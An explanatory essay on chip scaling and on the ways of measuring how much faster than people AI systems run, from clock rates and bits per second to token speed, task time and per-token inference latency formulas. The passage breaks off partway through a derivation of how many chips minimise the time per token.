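# Hardware Scaling, Sensor Data and How Much Faster Than People AI Could Run

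## From single processors to data centres: the background

The speed of an artificial intelligence (AI) system relative to a person is the time the person needs for a piece of work divided by the time the system needs for the same work. If a person takes an hour to write a letter and a program drafts it in one minute, the speed ratio is 60. The ratio depends on the work, the software and the hardware, and the hardware has changed a great deal. A typical personal computer of the 1990s had one processor. Today's language models run on racks of linked chips in data centres, and the largest fleets hold about a million chips. Some writers infer from this growth that AI will think thousands or even millions of times faster than people. Others hold that extra chips mostly allow more copies of a model to run and leave each copy about as fast as before. Judging between these views requires knowing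 how chips used to get faster, why that stopped, and what a language model does when it produces a word.

### Clock rate and why it stalled

A processor works in steps timed by a clock signal. The clock rate is the number of steps per second, so a 3 gigahertz (GHz) chip takes 3 billion steps each second. When a program does one thing after another, a higher clock rate makes it finish sooner with no effort from the programmer. Clock rates rose quickly for a long time. Shekhar Borkar of Intel plotted the company's products by date and found that frequency had doubled with every chip generation of two to three years, when theory predicted a rise of only 43 percent. Design improvements raised performance further. Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, estimated that single-processor performance grew 52 percent a year in the best years, doubling about every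 20 months.

This rested on a regularity that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM identified in the early 1970s. According to Ghose (2024), in *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures*, each new manufacturing generation halved both the area of a transistor and the power it consumed. A switching transistor's power is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it must move per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock rate. Suppose a new generation shrinks every length to 0.7 of what it was. Capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value, voltage can fall by the same factor, and the smaller transistor can switch about 1.43 times as fast. Power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or 0.49 of what it was. The transistor also takes up 0.49 of its old area, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. Designers therefore got twice as many transistors in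 the same area, running about 40 percent faster, with no extra heat to remove.

Then the voltage stopped falling. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) lists two physical limits: engineers struggled to bring the voltage below about 1 volt, and the insulating layer inside the transistor leaked current once it was less than seven atoms thick. With V fixed, the same formula gives a power per transistor of 0.7 × 1 × 1.43, or 1.0, on half the area, so heat per square millimetre now doubles with each generation if the clock rate keeps rising. According to Ghose, projections at the time showed that ordinary passive cooling would soon fail to carry the heat away.

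The programmer Herb Sutter described the break in clock speed growth in a March 2005 Dr. Dobb's article, *A Fundamental Turn Toward Concurrency in Software*. Intel's chips had passed 2 GHz in August 2001, and on the old trend they would have reached 10 GHz by the time he wrote. Instead, the fastest chips ran at about 3.4 GHz, and Intel had abandoned its plan for a 4 GHz model the previous autumn. Sutter dated the flattening to the start of 2003. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) dates it to May 2004, when Intel cancelled its latest single-core project, and The Shape of Code dates it to 2007. The disagreement matters little, because the plateau has lasted. Top consumer chips in 2026 still run at single-digit gigahertz, according to why-how's *Why CPU clock speeds stopped climbing*. In Hennessy and Patterson's chart, the yearly gain in performance falls from 52 percent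 to 23, then 12, then 3, a rate at which performance takes more than twenty years to double.

### From multicore chips to data centres

Transistors kept shrinking after the clock rate stalled, so manufacturers used them to put several complete processors, or cores, on one chip. This helps when the work can be split into parts that run at the same time. Sutter expected a two-core chip to run at less than double the speed even in the ideal case, and he expected no gain for a program that runs as a single sequence of instructions, as most programs did at the time.

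The graphics processing unit (GPU) takes the same idea much further. Drawing an image means doing nearly the same small calculation for every pixel, so GPU designers left out much of the circuitry that helps an ordinary processor (a CPU) handle varied instructions and used the transistors for arithmetic instead. The Nvidia GeForce GTX 280, a desktop graphics card of the late 2000s, had 240 simple cores in 30 groups of eight and could keep thousands of small tasks in progress at once. Later GPUs have thousands of cores. Neural networks run well on GPUs because most of their computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result can be calculated separately.

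In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng of Stanford showed how much GPUs could speed up AI training. They trained several networks on one GTX 280 GPU and on a dual-core 3.16 GHz processor running well-tuned software. On a fully connected layer with 45 million adjustable numbers, the GPU processed a million training examples in about 29 minutes, while the processor took nearly 35 hours, a factor of 72.6. On the smallest layer tested, the factor was only 12.9, because small tables do not involve enough work to keep all the GPU's cores busy.

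Nvidia's own account, Merritt's *Why GPUs Are Great for AI*, has helped to make the result famous but describes it slightly differently. It dates the work to 2008 and reports a 70-fold speed-up with two GPUs on a model of 100 million parameters. The original paper includes a network of about that size and reports that its training time fell from several weeks to around a day. But the 70-fold figure comes from the smaller, more densely connected layer. The larger network was more loosely connected, and models of its type ran only about ten times faster on the GPU in the group's tests.

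Two details of the experiment matter for the speed of later systems. First, the training method was sequential. Each adjustment to the network depended on the ones before it, so the researchers could not simply give different stretches of the work to different machines. Instead, they divided up the arithmetic inside each step. Parallel hardware can therefore speed up a serial process if each step contains enough work to share out. Second, moving data could take much longer than calculating with it. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers took about 20 milliseconds on their equipment. The calculation took 0.5 percent of that time, and moving numbers in and out of the GPU's memory took the rest. When the researchers moved the data for 25 multiplications together, the calculation's share rose to as much as 25 percent.

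Researchers could now train larger networks in two ways, which *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* calls "scaling out" (using more machines) and "scaling up" (using GPUs in place of ordinary processors). Google scaled out. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* describes how Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained one network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines, with 16,000 cores in all. R&D World reported that Ng's team at Stanford then built a network of the same size with three GPU servers, and one with 11.2 billion parameters using 16. Since then the industry has scaled both out and up. Chip designers have also built processors specifically for neural networks. The first version of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) could perform 65,536 multiply-and-add operations in every clock cycle, and Hennessy and Patterson report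 that it was 29 times as fast as a general-purpose CPU on a mix of Google's workloads.

Fast cables let many such chips work on a single model. Merritt describes an Nvidia system that joins up to 256 processor modules into what software can treat as one GPU with 144 terabytes of shared memory. A data centre holds many racks of this kind. Peake reports in *AI Chip Architectures* that Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips. The company Cerebras has instead made the chip itself bigger. Chip factories normally print many processors on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut them apart. Cerebras keeps the wafer whole, so data can travel between cores without leaving the silicon.

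### How a language model runs

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists go through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by large tables of stored values, called weights or parameters, and passes the result to the next layer. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces a score for each token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and starts another pass.

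Training sets the model's weights. The model predicts the next token at many places in an existing text, and the training software compares the predictions with the real tokens and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Since the text already exists, thousands of tokens can go through the same weights at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. Inference is the use of the finished model. The model can still read a user's prompt in one go, because the whole prompt is available at the start, but it has to generate its answer in order. Peake points out that token N+1 cannot begin until token N exists, and that each new token takes a full pass over every weight in the model, plus a reading of the stored record of the tokens so far. A method that needs little computation can partly reduce this delay by drafting several tokens for the full model to check in one pass, but the model still has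 to determine the earlier tokens before the later ones.

Fetching billions of weights from memory to produce one token leaves most of the arithmetic units idle. The limit is usually memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. Bandwidth has grown much more slowly than arithmetic capacity, a gap that engineers call the memory wall. The Stanford group had a similar problem with its 20-millisecond multiplication, and the remedy is also similar. Operators process many users' requests together in a batch, so that each weight fetched is used for all of them.

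Batching makes it important to distinguish latency from throughput. Latency is the time one piece of work takes from start to finish, and throughput is the total work a system completes per second. A stream here means one running copy of a model, producing one sequence of tokens. If, for example, a server advanced 100 streams together and each gained 50 tokens per second, the stream speed would be 50 tokens per second and the throughput would be 5,000. Adding a second, identical server would raise the throughput to 10,000, but no answer would arrive sooner. Treating throughput as the speed at which the model "thinks" would therefore overstate that speed by a factor of 100 with one server and 200 with two.

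### Amdahl's law

How far can extra hardware shorten a single job? The standard answer goes back to the computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967), who was arguing against the enthusiasts for multiple processors. He observed that about 40 percent of the instructions in real computing work went on managing data, that this housekeeping seemed to be sequential by nature, and that special-purpose machines might cut it by a factor of two but hardly by three. Even then, he concluded, housekeeping alone would hold the total gain to between five and seven times. His paper contains no equation. Later writers condensed the argument into one:

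overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the fraction of the original running time that an improvement affects, and s is the factor by which that part gets faster. If 90 minutes of a 100-minute job can benefit (p = 0.9) and that part becomes a hundred times faster (s = 100), it shrinks to 0.9 minutes. The other 10 minutes remain, so the job takes 10.9 minutes, an overall speed-up of 9.2. With infinitely fast hardware for the 90 minutes, the speed-up would be 10.

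One of the two limitations Ghose notes is that the formula leaves out the time processors spend coordinating, which grows as more of them have to wait for one another. The formula therefore overestimates the speedup from adding processors. In an example he constructed, with 32 cores and a program that is 99 percent parallel, performance peaks at 24 simultaneous tasks and then declines. Chips that share one forward pass also lose time to coordination, because they must repeatedly stop to combine their partial results, and each stop adds a fixed delay (the synchronization latency).

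The other limitation works in the opposite direction, because Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size, whereas people with more processors tend to take on bigger jobs. Gustafson's law covers that case. It gives the gain as (1 − p) + p × s, where p is now measured as a share of the running time on the parallel machine. For p = 0.9 and s = 100, the gain is 90.1. This is consistent with the 9.2 from Amdahl's law, which measures how much sooner a given job ends, while 90.1 measures how much more work fits into the same time. Much of the disagreement over fast AI seems to come from confusing these two quantities. A data centre with a hundred times the chips may well do nearly a hundred times the work, but we can infer very little from that about how long one chain of reasoning takes.

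*HEPP*, a short Foresight Institute note on "human equivalent processing power", argues that adding processors will not help much if intelligence is strongly serial, but will if it is parallel. It favours the parallel view, partly because the brain is so parallel. In language models, the arithmetic within each token is almost all parallel, but the tokens of one answer have to be generated in order. The number of chips or cores is therefore not enough to determine how much faster than people AI systems could run. The answer also depends on the measure of speed and the date in question.

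## Choosing what "faster than a person" means

Writers who call AI faster than people may be using any of at least four measurements. Some compare how often the parts of a computer and a brain switch on and off. Others compare how much information a person and a machine handle per second, or how many tokens a model writes against how many a person reads or types. A fourth approach is to give both the same task and time them. Depending on the measurement, the same model can come out ten million times as fast as a person or less than twice as fast.

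### Switching rates and speed superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the usual term for a faster mind, "speed superintelligence", in *Superintelligence* (2014). In Pablo's paraphrase, in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry *Speed superintelligence*, such a mind has the abilities of a typical human mind but works much faster. Bostrom's simplest example was a whole brain emulation, a program that reproduces the workings of a brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reprints his passage on what such emulations could do. An emulation running at 10,000 times the speed of a brain would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

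These figures come from simple multiplication. An eight-hour day times a million is 913 years, and a four-hour afternoon times 10,000 is about four and a half years, which is enough for a doctorate. Bostrom adds that a mind running 10,000 times faster than a person's could watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours. That estimate is a little high, since a one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, which would seem like an hour and a quarter at that speed.

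An emulation is a special case because it would go through the same steps as a brain. If every step took a ten-thousandth of the time, all thinking made up of those steps, including reading, planning and writing, would be 10,000 times faster. A language model does not follow the brain's steps, so its speed advantage over a person can be large for one activity and small or absent for another. Any single factor for a language model therefore has to be chosen on some other basis.

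In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares estimate the speedup from hardware. They observe that transistors can switch billions of times per second, while even unusually fast neurons fire only about a hundred times. Dividing one billion by a hundred gives a factor of ten million. They then allow 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike, which reduces the factor to 10,000.

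Yudkowsky and Soares explain the allowance of a thousand operations per spike in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. The operations run in series, each depending on the one before, and any number of other transistors may work in parallel. They imagine hundreds of transistors that represent the firing state of one neuron and change that state 1,000 times in a row for every spike. The allowance covers only the information that a spike passes on, not a simulation of the neuron's chemistry. Working out whether the neuron should fire is a separate computation. They know of no scientific consensus on its size, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in series.

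The 1,000 is a count of consecutive steps, which makes it easier to defend than if it were a total. A processor takes around eight clock cycles to do a multiplication, so 1,000 cycles leave room for about 125 multiplications in a row. Some critics have attacked the figure as absurdly low, and they would be right if it were a total, since a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers contains about 20,000 transistors. "Modern hardware" here means today's transistors, and the argument concerns what someone could in principle build from them. It does not imply that any existing AI system thinks 10,000 times faster than a person.

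### Why a clock tick is not a unit of thought

Ege Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, objected to this way of reasoning because no useful piece of a model's work fits into one tick of the clock. His example was Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU that ticks up to 1.41 billion times per second. Reaching the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 ticks, and reaching the next level takes 200 to 350. Even the smallest matrix multiplication (multiplying two tables of numbers) takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or about 6,300 ticks. One large enough to use the chip well takes about 100 microseconds.

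Erdil then assumed a model with 100 layers and two such multiplications in each layer, each of which has to wait for the previous one. That makes 200 multiplications of 100 microseconds each, or 20 milliseconds per token, which gives 50 tokens per second in one stream. In those 20 milliseconds, the chip's clock ticks 28 million times and a neuron that fires 100 times per second fires twice. A token is surely worth more than two spikes of a single neuron, but we can't determine from the switching rates how much more. The figure of 50 is out of date, but the objection still holds at 750 tokens per second, now a realistic number for a fast service, because a chip with the A100's clock would tick almost two million times for each token.

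Erdil also compared total computing capacity. He estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, roughly the same as Nvidia's H100 GPU, but uses 20 watts to the H100's 700. The leading models of 2024 probably needed between 10^11 and 10^12 operations per token. Hardware with the brain's capacity could therefore run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, and he concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

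This part of Erdil's case seems weaker to me. A chip's rating counts results that the chip delivers to its user. The figure for the brain, as a commenter pointed out, is an estimate of how much arithmetic it would take to imitate the brain's activity, and nobody can use their own 10^15 operations per second to run a language model or even to multiply two long numbers quickly. Total computation is also a measure of throughput. Erdil multiplies 10^15 by 8 billion people to get 8 × 10^24 operations per second for humanity, and suggests that machines that far exceeded this would be faster than humans in an important sense. They would certainly do more thinking, but they wouldn't necessarily finish any one line of thought sooner.

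Defenders of the switching comparison answer that faster hardware lets a less efficient algorithm keep up. If a chip takes its steps ten times as fast as a brain, it can run a program that needs ten times as many steps and still solve the same problem in the same time. On this view, a ratio of ten million means that a program could take ten million times as many steps as a person's brain and still finish at the same time. The ratio alone therefore doesn't determine how fast AI would run, because that also depends on how many steps the software takes. Erdil's figure of 28 million ticks per token suggests that current software takes a great many.

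Another defence is based on heat. A desktop processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre, or 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre if the chip is a millimetre thick. A brain that gives off 10 watts from a litre of tissue produces only 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre. Designers usually raise the clock rate when a chip can tolerate more heat, so the commenter who made this calculation expected that once somebody learns to run the brain's computation on silicon, it will soon run many times faster there. The factor of 100,000 is rough. It halves with Erdil's figure of 20 watts, and would shrink a good deal further if we counted the volume of the heat sink. Heat also stopped clock rates from rising in the 2000s, so there is little room left to speed up silicon this way. The argument does establish that evolution had to work within a tight limit on energy, which favours a very large number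 of slow parts, and that engineers who can draw on a power station don't face the same limit.

One commenter, an engineer who works on inference chips, estimated what hardware it would take to turn switching speed into thinking speed. He proposed giving every weight in a model its own multiplying unit, so that no weight has to be moved from memory. By his count, an H100 has about 564,000 such units. Running one copy of a model with 175 billion weights would take 310,000 times as much silicon, and he thought it might run one to two million times as fast as a brain. Erdil replied that the speed of light would limit such a machine. A single chip with 10^15 units would cover about two square kilometres, and a signal can cross one kilometre at most 300,000 times per second. The engineer answered that designers would use thousands of separate chips with optical links, with each group working on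 one layer. But he did not expect anyone to build the machine, because the same silicon and power would earn more running many slower streams at once.

### Information rate

Information rate allows people and machines to be compared without any assumption about neurons. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) surveyed nearly a century of measurements and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, which covered the paper after the journal Neuron published it, gives a range of roughly 5 to 20 bits per second.

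The main example is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute, which is two words per second, or ten characters at five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit once the reader knows what came before, far less than if each keystroke were a free choice among all the keys. The typist therefore handles 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability, and their speed drops sharply when they copy random letters. The calculation leaves out how hard the typist hits the keys, which doesn't affect the task.

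Zheng and Meister tested whether the fingers are the bottleneck by looking at blindfold Rubik's cube contests, in which players inspect the cube first and move it afterwards. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder inspected his for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second with hardly any movement. Memory champions are not much faster. One memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes (4.9 bits per second), and another memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds (17.7 bits per second). Meister told The Transmitter, in *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, that perception, speech and movement all seem to run at matching rates.

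The senses take in information much faster than people act on it. Each colour-sensitive cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has 6 million of them, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion and calculate that the eye takes in 100 million times as much information as a person acts on. The ratio falls to ten million if measured at the optic nerve, which carries at most about 100 million bits per second because circuits in the retina have already compressed the image.

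Some entries in their own table are well above 10 bits per second, with reading at 28 to 45 and speech, averaged over 17 languages, at 39. Part of the gap comes from how each estimate treats context. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to estimate how surprising each word of recorded English conversation was, given the words before it, and found an average of 13.2 bits per second. A listener who follows the conversation can predict many of its words, and the estimate of 39 takes less account of that. The rate in the 2024 study also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 5 bits per second.

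A more basic criticism is that the measure leaves out the unconscious signals we use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told the New York Times (Zimmer, 2024) that counting them would produce a vastly higher rate, though he found the original argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has an interest in the question, calculated 465 bits per second for posture alone, based on 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, updated ten times per second. But this treats every joint as independent and every position as equally likely, so the real figure must be lower, though it could easily still be above 10 bits per second.

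*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) states two limits of the figure of 10 bits per second. The figure counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, and all existing estimates come from people acting through a natural body and a fixed interface. It therefore describes how fast people turn information into deliberate action. Because it doesn't measure everything the brain does, it should not be compared with everything a computer does.

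Zimmer puts a high-definition video stream at about 5 million bits per second. That is 500,000 times faster than human behaviour, at 10 bits per second, but 320 times slower than the 1.6 billion bits per second that one eye can take in. Neither ratio measures how fast an AI system could understand the video. A fair comparison would compare a person's input with a machine's input, or their outputs with each other.

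Zheng and Meister argue that deliberate thought is serial. Chess grandmasters consider one line of play at a time, and people at a party follow one conversation. A person is therefore something like a single stream of a language model's output, which is another reason 10 bits per second is a useful figure to compare with the speed of one stream. A server's total output across thousands of users should be compared with that of thousands of people.

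### Tokens against reading and writing

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that ten bits per second is roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation. For text, we can therefore count words instead of bits. We then have to choose a human rate to compare against, because people read, speak and type at quite different rates.

A reader who spends 250 milliseconds on each word reads four words per second, or 240 per minute. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 5.3 tokens per second. The other rates below come from Zheng and Meister, who cite 160 words per minute as a comfortable pace for narration and 120 for an advanced typist, and from Zimmer, who reports an average typing speed of 51 words per minute among 168,000 volunteers. The last two columns compare these rates with stream speeds of 54 and 750 tokens per second, whose sources are given under measured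 speeds below.

| Human activity | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Ratio at 54 tokens per second | Ratio at 750 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (assumed rate) | 240 | 5.3 | 10 | 141 |
| Listening to narration | 160 | 3.6 | 15 | 211 |
| Typing, advanced | 120 | 2.7 | 20 | 281 |
| Typing, average | 51 | 1.1 | 48 | 662 |

The same model is 141 times faster than a person reading and 662 times faster than one typing. Converting to bits gives the same ratio as for the advanced typist. At 1 bit per character, 750 tokens per second is about 2,800 bits per second, and dividing by 10 gives 281. Erdil called 50 tokens per second not too far from human reading speed, but it is more than nine times as fast as a person reading at 250 milliseconds per word.

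These ratios are meaningful when the quantity of text matters. A company that wanted people to read everything one model writes at 750 tokens per second would need 141 readers working without a break. The ratios are much less useful for comparing speed of thought. An average typist could type an 80,000-word thesis in 26 hours, but a thesis takes years because nearly all the time goes into deciding what to write. A commenter under Erdil's post calculated that 50 tokens per second is about 18,000 lines of code per hour, easily a hundred times what a developer writes. He conceded that the models of 2024 could produce little beyond routine code at that rate.

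Speed also trades off against quality. A model with fewer layers produces each token sooner, but the token is usually worse. Erdil pointed out that GPT-3.5 was quicker per token than GPT-4, although most people would have said that GPT-4 solved difficult problems faster. By token speed alone, a program that prints random words would beat every model. Comparing token speeds therefore only makes sense for systems whose tokens are about equally useful, and there is little reason to think that a model's tokens and a person's words are equally useful.

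### Time to finish a task

Timing a person and a model on the same task, to the same standard, avoids this problem, but it only works if both can do the task. A commenter who proposed this measure to Erdil thought that 2024 models were 10 to 100 times faster than people on such tasks. Erdil objected that by the same logic a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. The commenter agreed that in this sense it does, and suggested focusing on the harder tasks that both systems can do.

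If the model spends all its time generating tokens one after another, the ratio is easy to calculate:

speed ratio = T × v / N

Here T is the person's time in seconds, v is the stream speed and N is the number of tokens the model generates to reach the answer, including any written reasoning, which can be many times longer than the answer itself. Suppose a problem takes a person ten minutes and the model 20,000 tokens. At 750 tokens per second, the model finishes in 27 seconds and is 22.5 times faster than the person. At 54 tokens per second, it takes a little over six minutes and is only 1.6 times faster.

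Why has 141 become 22.5? In ten minutes, a person could read 3,200 tokens. The model uses 20,000, which is 6.25 times as many, and 141 divided by 6.25 is 22.5. Any ratio based on token speed needs this correction, and the correction varies far more than the speed does. For the same ten-minute problem:

| Tokens the model needs | Ratio at 54 tokens per second | Ratio at 750 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
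| 2,000 | 16 | 225 |
| 20,000 | 1.6 | 22.5 |
| 200,000 | 0.16 | 2.3 |

If a problem takes 200,000 tokens, the slower service needs more than an hour to solve what a person solves in ten minutes. The model takes as long as the person at 32,400 tokens on the slower service and 450,000 on the faster one. Failed attempts also reduce the speedup. If the model succeeds only half the time, each attempt is independent and failures are easy to spot, it needs two attempts on average, which cuts a speedup of 22.5 times to about 11.

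The standard of quality can also change the result. Around 1997, IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to play about as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Erdil argued that chess programs on ordinary computers could also have reached that level, but only with orders of magnitude more time than a human player had. They were therefore slower than people at playing like a champion, even though they were already much faster at playing like a beginner. Another commenter replied that extra time in those days helped people more than programs, because strong players concentrated on the few most promising lines while programs searched almost everything. If that is right, the speed ratio between programs and people depended on the length of the game, and a ratio measured on ten-minute problems may not hold for projects that take months.

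A long project also involves steps other than generating tokens. One commenter expected future AI systems to do each part of founding a company, from studying tax law to redesigning the product, 10 to 100 times faster than a good human founder. He excluded time spent waiting for other people, which in a real company could make up most of the elapsed time.

### Matching the measure to the question

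Switching rates are a reasonable starting point for asking what physics permits, or how fast a brain emulation might one day run. They give a ceiling that depends on an assumption about how many steps in series the thinking requires, and that assumption should be stated with the number. Information rate is the right measure of how much a person can take in from a screen, a dashboard or a brain implant. Comparing token speed with reading speed shows whether people can keep up with what a model writes. A forecast of when software, a proof or a research project will be finished needs the time it takes to finish that kind of work, including the tokens used and the failed attempts. Throughput is the right measure of how much work a country or a company could get done in total, as Erdil recommended.

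Readers can usually spot a misused measure from the ratio itself. A ratio in the millions with no task attached almost certainly comes from dividing a chip's clock rate by a neuron's firing rate. It would be the same whatever program the chip was running, so it can't measure how fast any particular program runs. A ratio that rises when a company buys a second server measures throughput. A ratio of around 100 million may come from comparing a machine's data input with a person's output of actions.

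A claim about finished work can always be converted into a number of tokens, which makes it easier to judge. Suppose the claim is that an AI system will do a researcher's year of work in a day. At 750 tokens per second, one stream produces 65 million tokens in 24 hours, so the claim can be true only if the longest chain of dependent steps in a year of research fits into 65 million tokens, with no waiting for experiments or colleagues. At 54 tokens per second, the chain would have to fit into fewer than 5 million.

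## Calculating how fast one copy of a model can run

A model ordinarily generates each token with one forward pass, so the speed of a single stream, in tokens per second, is one divided by the number of seconds a pass takes. The model's size and a few figures from the chip's data sheet are enough to estimate that time.

### The steps of the calculation

The estimate starts with three totals for one token. The first is the number of bytes to read, which is the number of weights times the bytes per weight, plus the size of the stored record of the text so far. The second is the number of arithmetic operations, about two per weight (a multiplication and an addition). The third is the number of times the chips sharing the computation must synchronize.

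The number of synchronizations depends on how engineers split the model across chips. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds different layers. A token passes through the chips one after another and spends as long in each layer as before, so the stream gets no faster. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every layer. The chips read their slices at the same time, which shortens the pass, but they need one another's results before they can continue.

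Dividing the totals by the hardware's rates gives:

time per token = max(bytes / total memory bandwidth, operations / total arithmetic rate) + synchronizations × delay per synchronization

The formula takes the larger of the first two times because a chip can fetch the next weights while it multiplies by the current ones. It adds the delays because the chips do little useful work while they wait.

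Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, used this formula in a study for Nvidia's research division. One of their models was Llama 3 405B, an openly available model from Meta with 405 billion weights in 126 layers. Suppose that each weight takes one byte (8 bits) and that 128 chips share the model. Each chip reads 4 terabytes per second (TB/s) and performs 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second. For one token:

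- Reading takes 405 GB / (128 × 4 TB/s) = 0.79 milliseconds.
- Arithmetic takes 810 billion operations / (128 × 2.25 × 10^15 per second) = 0.003 milliseconds.
- Synchronization takes 126 layers × 3 per layer × 1.5 microseconds = 0.57 milliseconds.

The arithmetic is done during the reading time and adds nothing to the total, which is 0.79 + 0.57 = 1.36 milliseconds per token, or about 740 tokens per second. The study's table gives 776 for a context of 4,000 tokens and 743 for one of 128,000. Our figure differs mostly because of units. The formula reproduces both of the study's figures exactly if we count a terabyte as 2^40 bytes, about 10 percent more than a trillion, and add the memory for the context.

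### Why reading takes longer than arithmetic

In this example, reading takes 280 times as long as the arithmetic, because a single stream uses each weight only once per token.

*All About Transformer Inference*, part of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, works this out for Google's TPU v5e chip. The chip can perform 197 trillion operations and read 820 billion bytes per second, or 240 operations for every byte. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in two operations per token, so a single stream needs only one operation per byte and the arithmetic units are busy 1/240 of the time. Keeping them fully busy would take a batch of about 240 streams, or 120 if the operator stores the weights in 8 bits but still calculates in 16. Arithmetic also becomes the limit when the model reads a prompt of more than 240 tokens, because the chip uses each weight it reads for many tokens at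 once.

The stored record of the text, called the KV cache, adds to the data that must be read. For every earlier token, each layer stores numbers called keys and values, which let the model use the token again without reprocessing it. In Llama 405B, they take 258,048 bytes per token of context at 8 bits, or about 34 GB for a context of 128,000 tokens. This is 8 percent of the size of the weights, and reading it lowers the study's figure from 776 to 743.

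Batching doesn't reduce the reading of keys and values, because each stream has its own context. The effect can be large in older models such as Llama 2 13B, where a context of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 GB at 16 bits, against 26 GB for the weights. On eight TPU v5e chips, How To Scale Your Model puts the minimum time per token at 4.98 milliseconds for one stream and 20.3 milliseconds for a batch of 16. Each stream's maximum speed therefore falls from about 200 tokens per second to 49. If the model kept one fifth as many keys and values, the minimum for a batch of 16 would be 7.2 milliseconds per token. Later Llama models use a design of this kind.

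### An estimate for chips that never wait

Without synchronization delays, adding chips could speed up a stream of tokens almost indefinitely. *Inference Economics of Language Models*, from the research institute Epoch AI, credits this observation to Steinhardt (2022). Each doubling of the cost per token would make generation four times as fast.

The argument treats a forward pass as L matrix multiplications in a row. Let C be a chip's operations per second and R the number of operations it can perform in the time it takes to read one byte. Engineers can cut each table of weights into square blocks and give each block to a different chip. If the blocks are too small, the chips spend their time moving data. A block of about R by R weights, with a batch of about R tokens, gives a chip roughly R³ operations to perform on roughly R² numbers, which is just enough to keep it busy. Each multiplication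 then takes R³/C, and ignoring constant factors, the whole pass takes

time per pass = L × R³ / C

The formula doesn't include the model's width because the extra blocks in a wider model go to additional chips that work at the same time.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second and reads about 2 trillion bytes per second, so R is 156. With the constant factor of 54, a multiplication takes 0.66 microseconds, or about 1.2 if the network between machines is the limit. Real chips reach perhaps 30 to 50 percent of their rated speed and have a fixed delay of about 1.5 microseconds, so 4 to 5 microseconds is more realistic. A model with 80 layers and two multiplications per layer would then need about 0.7 milliseconds per pass, or roughly 1,400 tokens per second. It would need 512 to 2,048 GPUs.

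An operator could run the model faster by using the chips less efficiently. Making the blocks and the batch k times smaller leaves each chip with 1/k³ of the work. The chip does this work at 1/k of its former efficiency, so it finishes in 1/k² of the time. Halving the efficiency therefore makes the stream four times as fast. Cutting it to a tenth would make the stream 100 times as fast, reducing the 0.7 milliseconds above to 0.007, or about 140,000 tokens per second.

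But the fixed delay doesn't shrink with the blocks. With 160 multiplications at 1.5 microseconds each, the delays alone take 0.24 milliseconds per token, which limits the stream to about 4,200 tokens per second. On an A100, the delay is already longer than the ideal calculation time of 0.66 or 1.2 microseconds, so the quadrupling rule barely applies.

### How waiting limits the number of chips

*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), the technical paper behind Epoch AI's summary, bases its estimate mainly on these delays. It starts with a simplified model that ignores the context and the limits on network bandwidth. Each layer has four multiplications in a row, and the GPUs synchronize after each one. A message takes about one microsecond to pass from one GPU to the next.

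With N GPUs, the best way to slice a large table is along both its rows and its columns, so about √N GPUs take part in each synchronization. If they pass their results around a ring, they need 2(√N − 1) steps. Let a be the number of layers times four times one microsecond, and let m be the time a single GPU would take to read all the weights. The time per token is

T = 2a(√N − 1) + m/N

A larger N shortens the reading but lengthens the waiting. The minimum is where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

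a/√N = m/N², so N = (m/a)^(2/3)

Putting this N back into the formula gives the shortest possible time:

T = 3 × a^(2/3) × m^(1/3) − 2a

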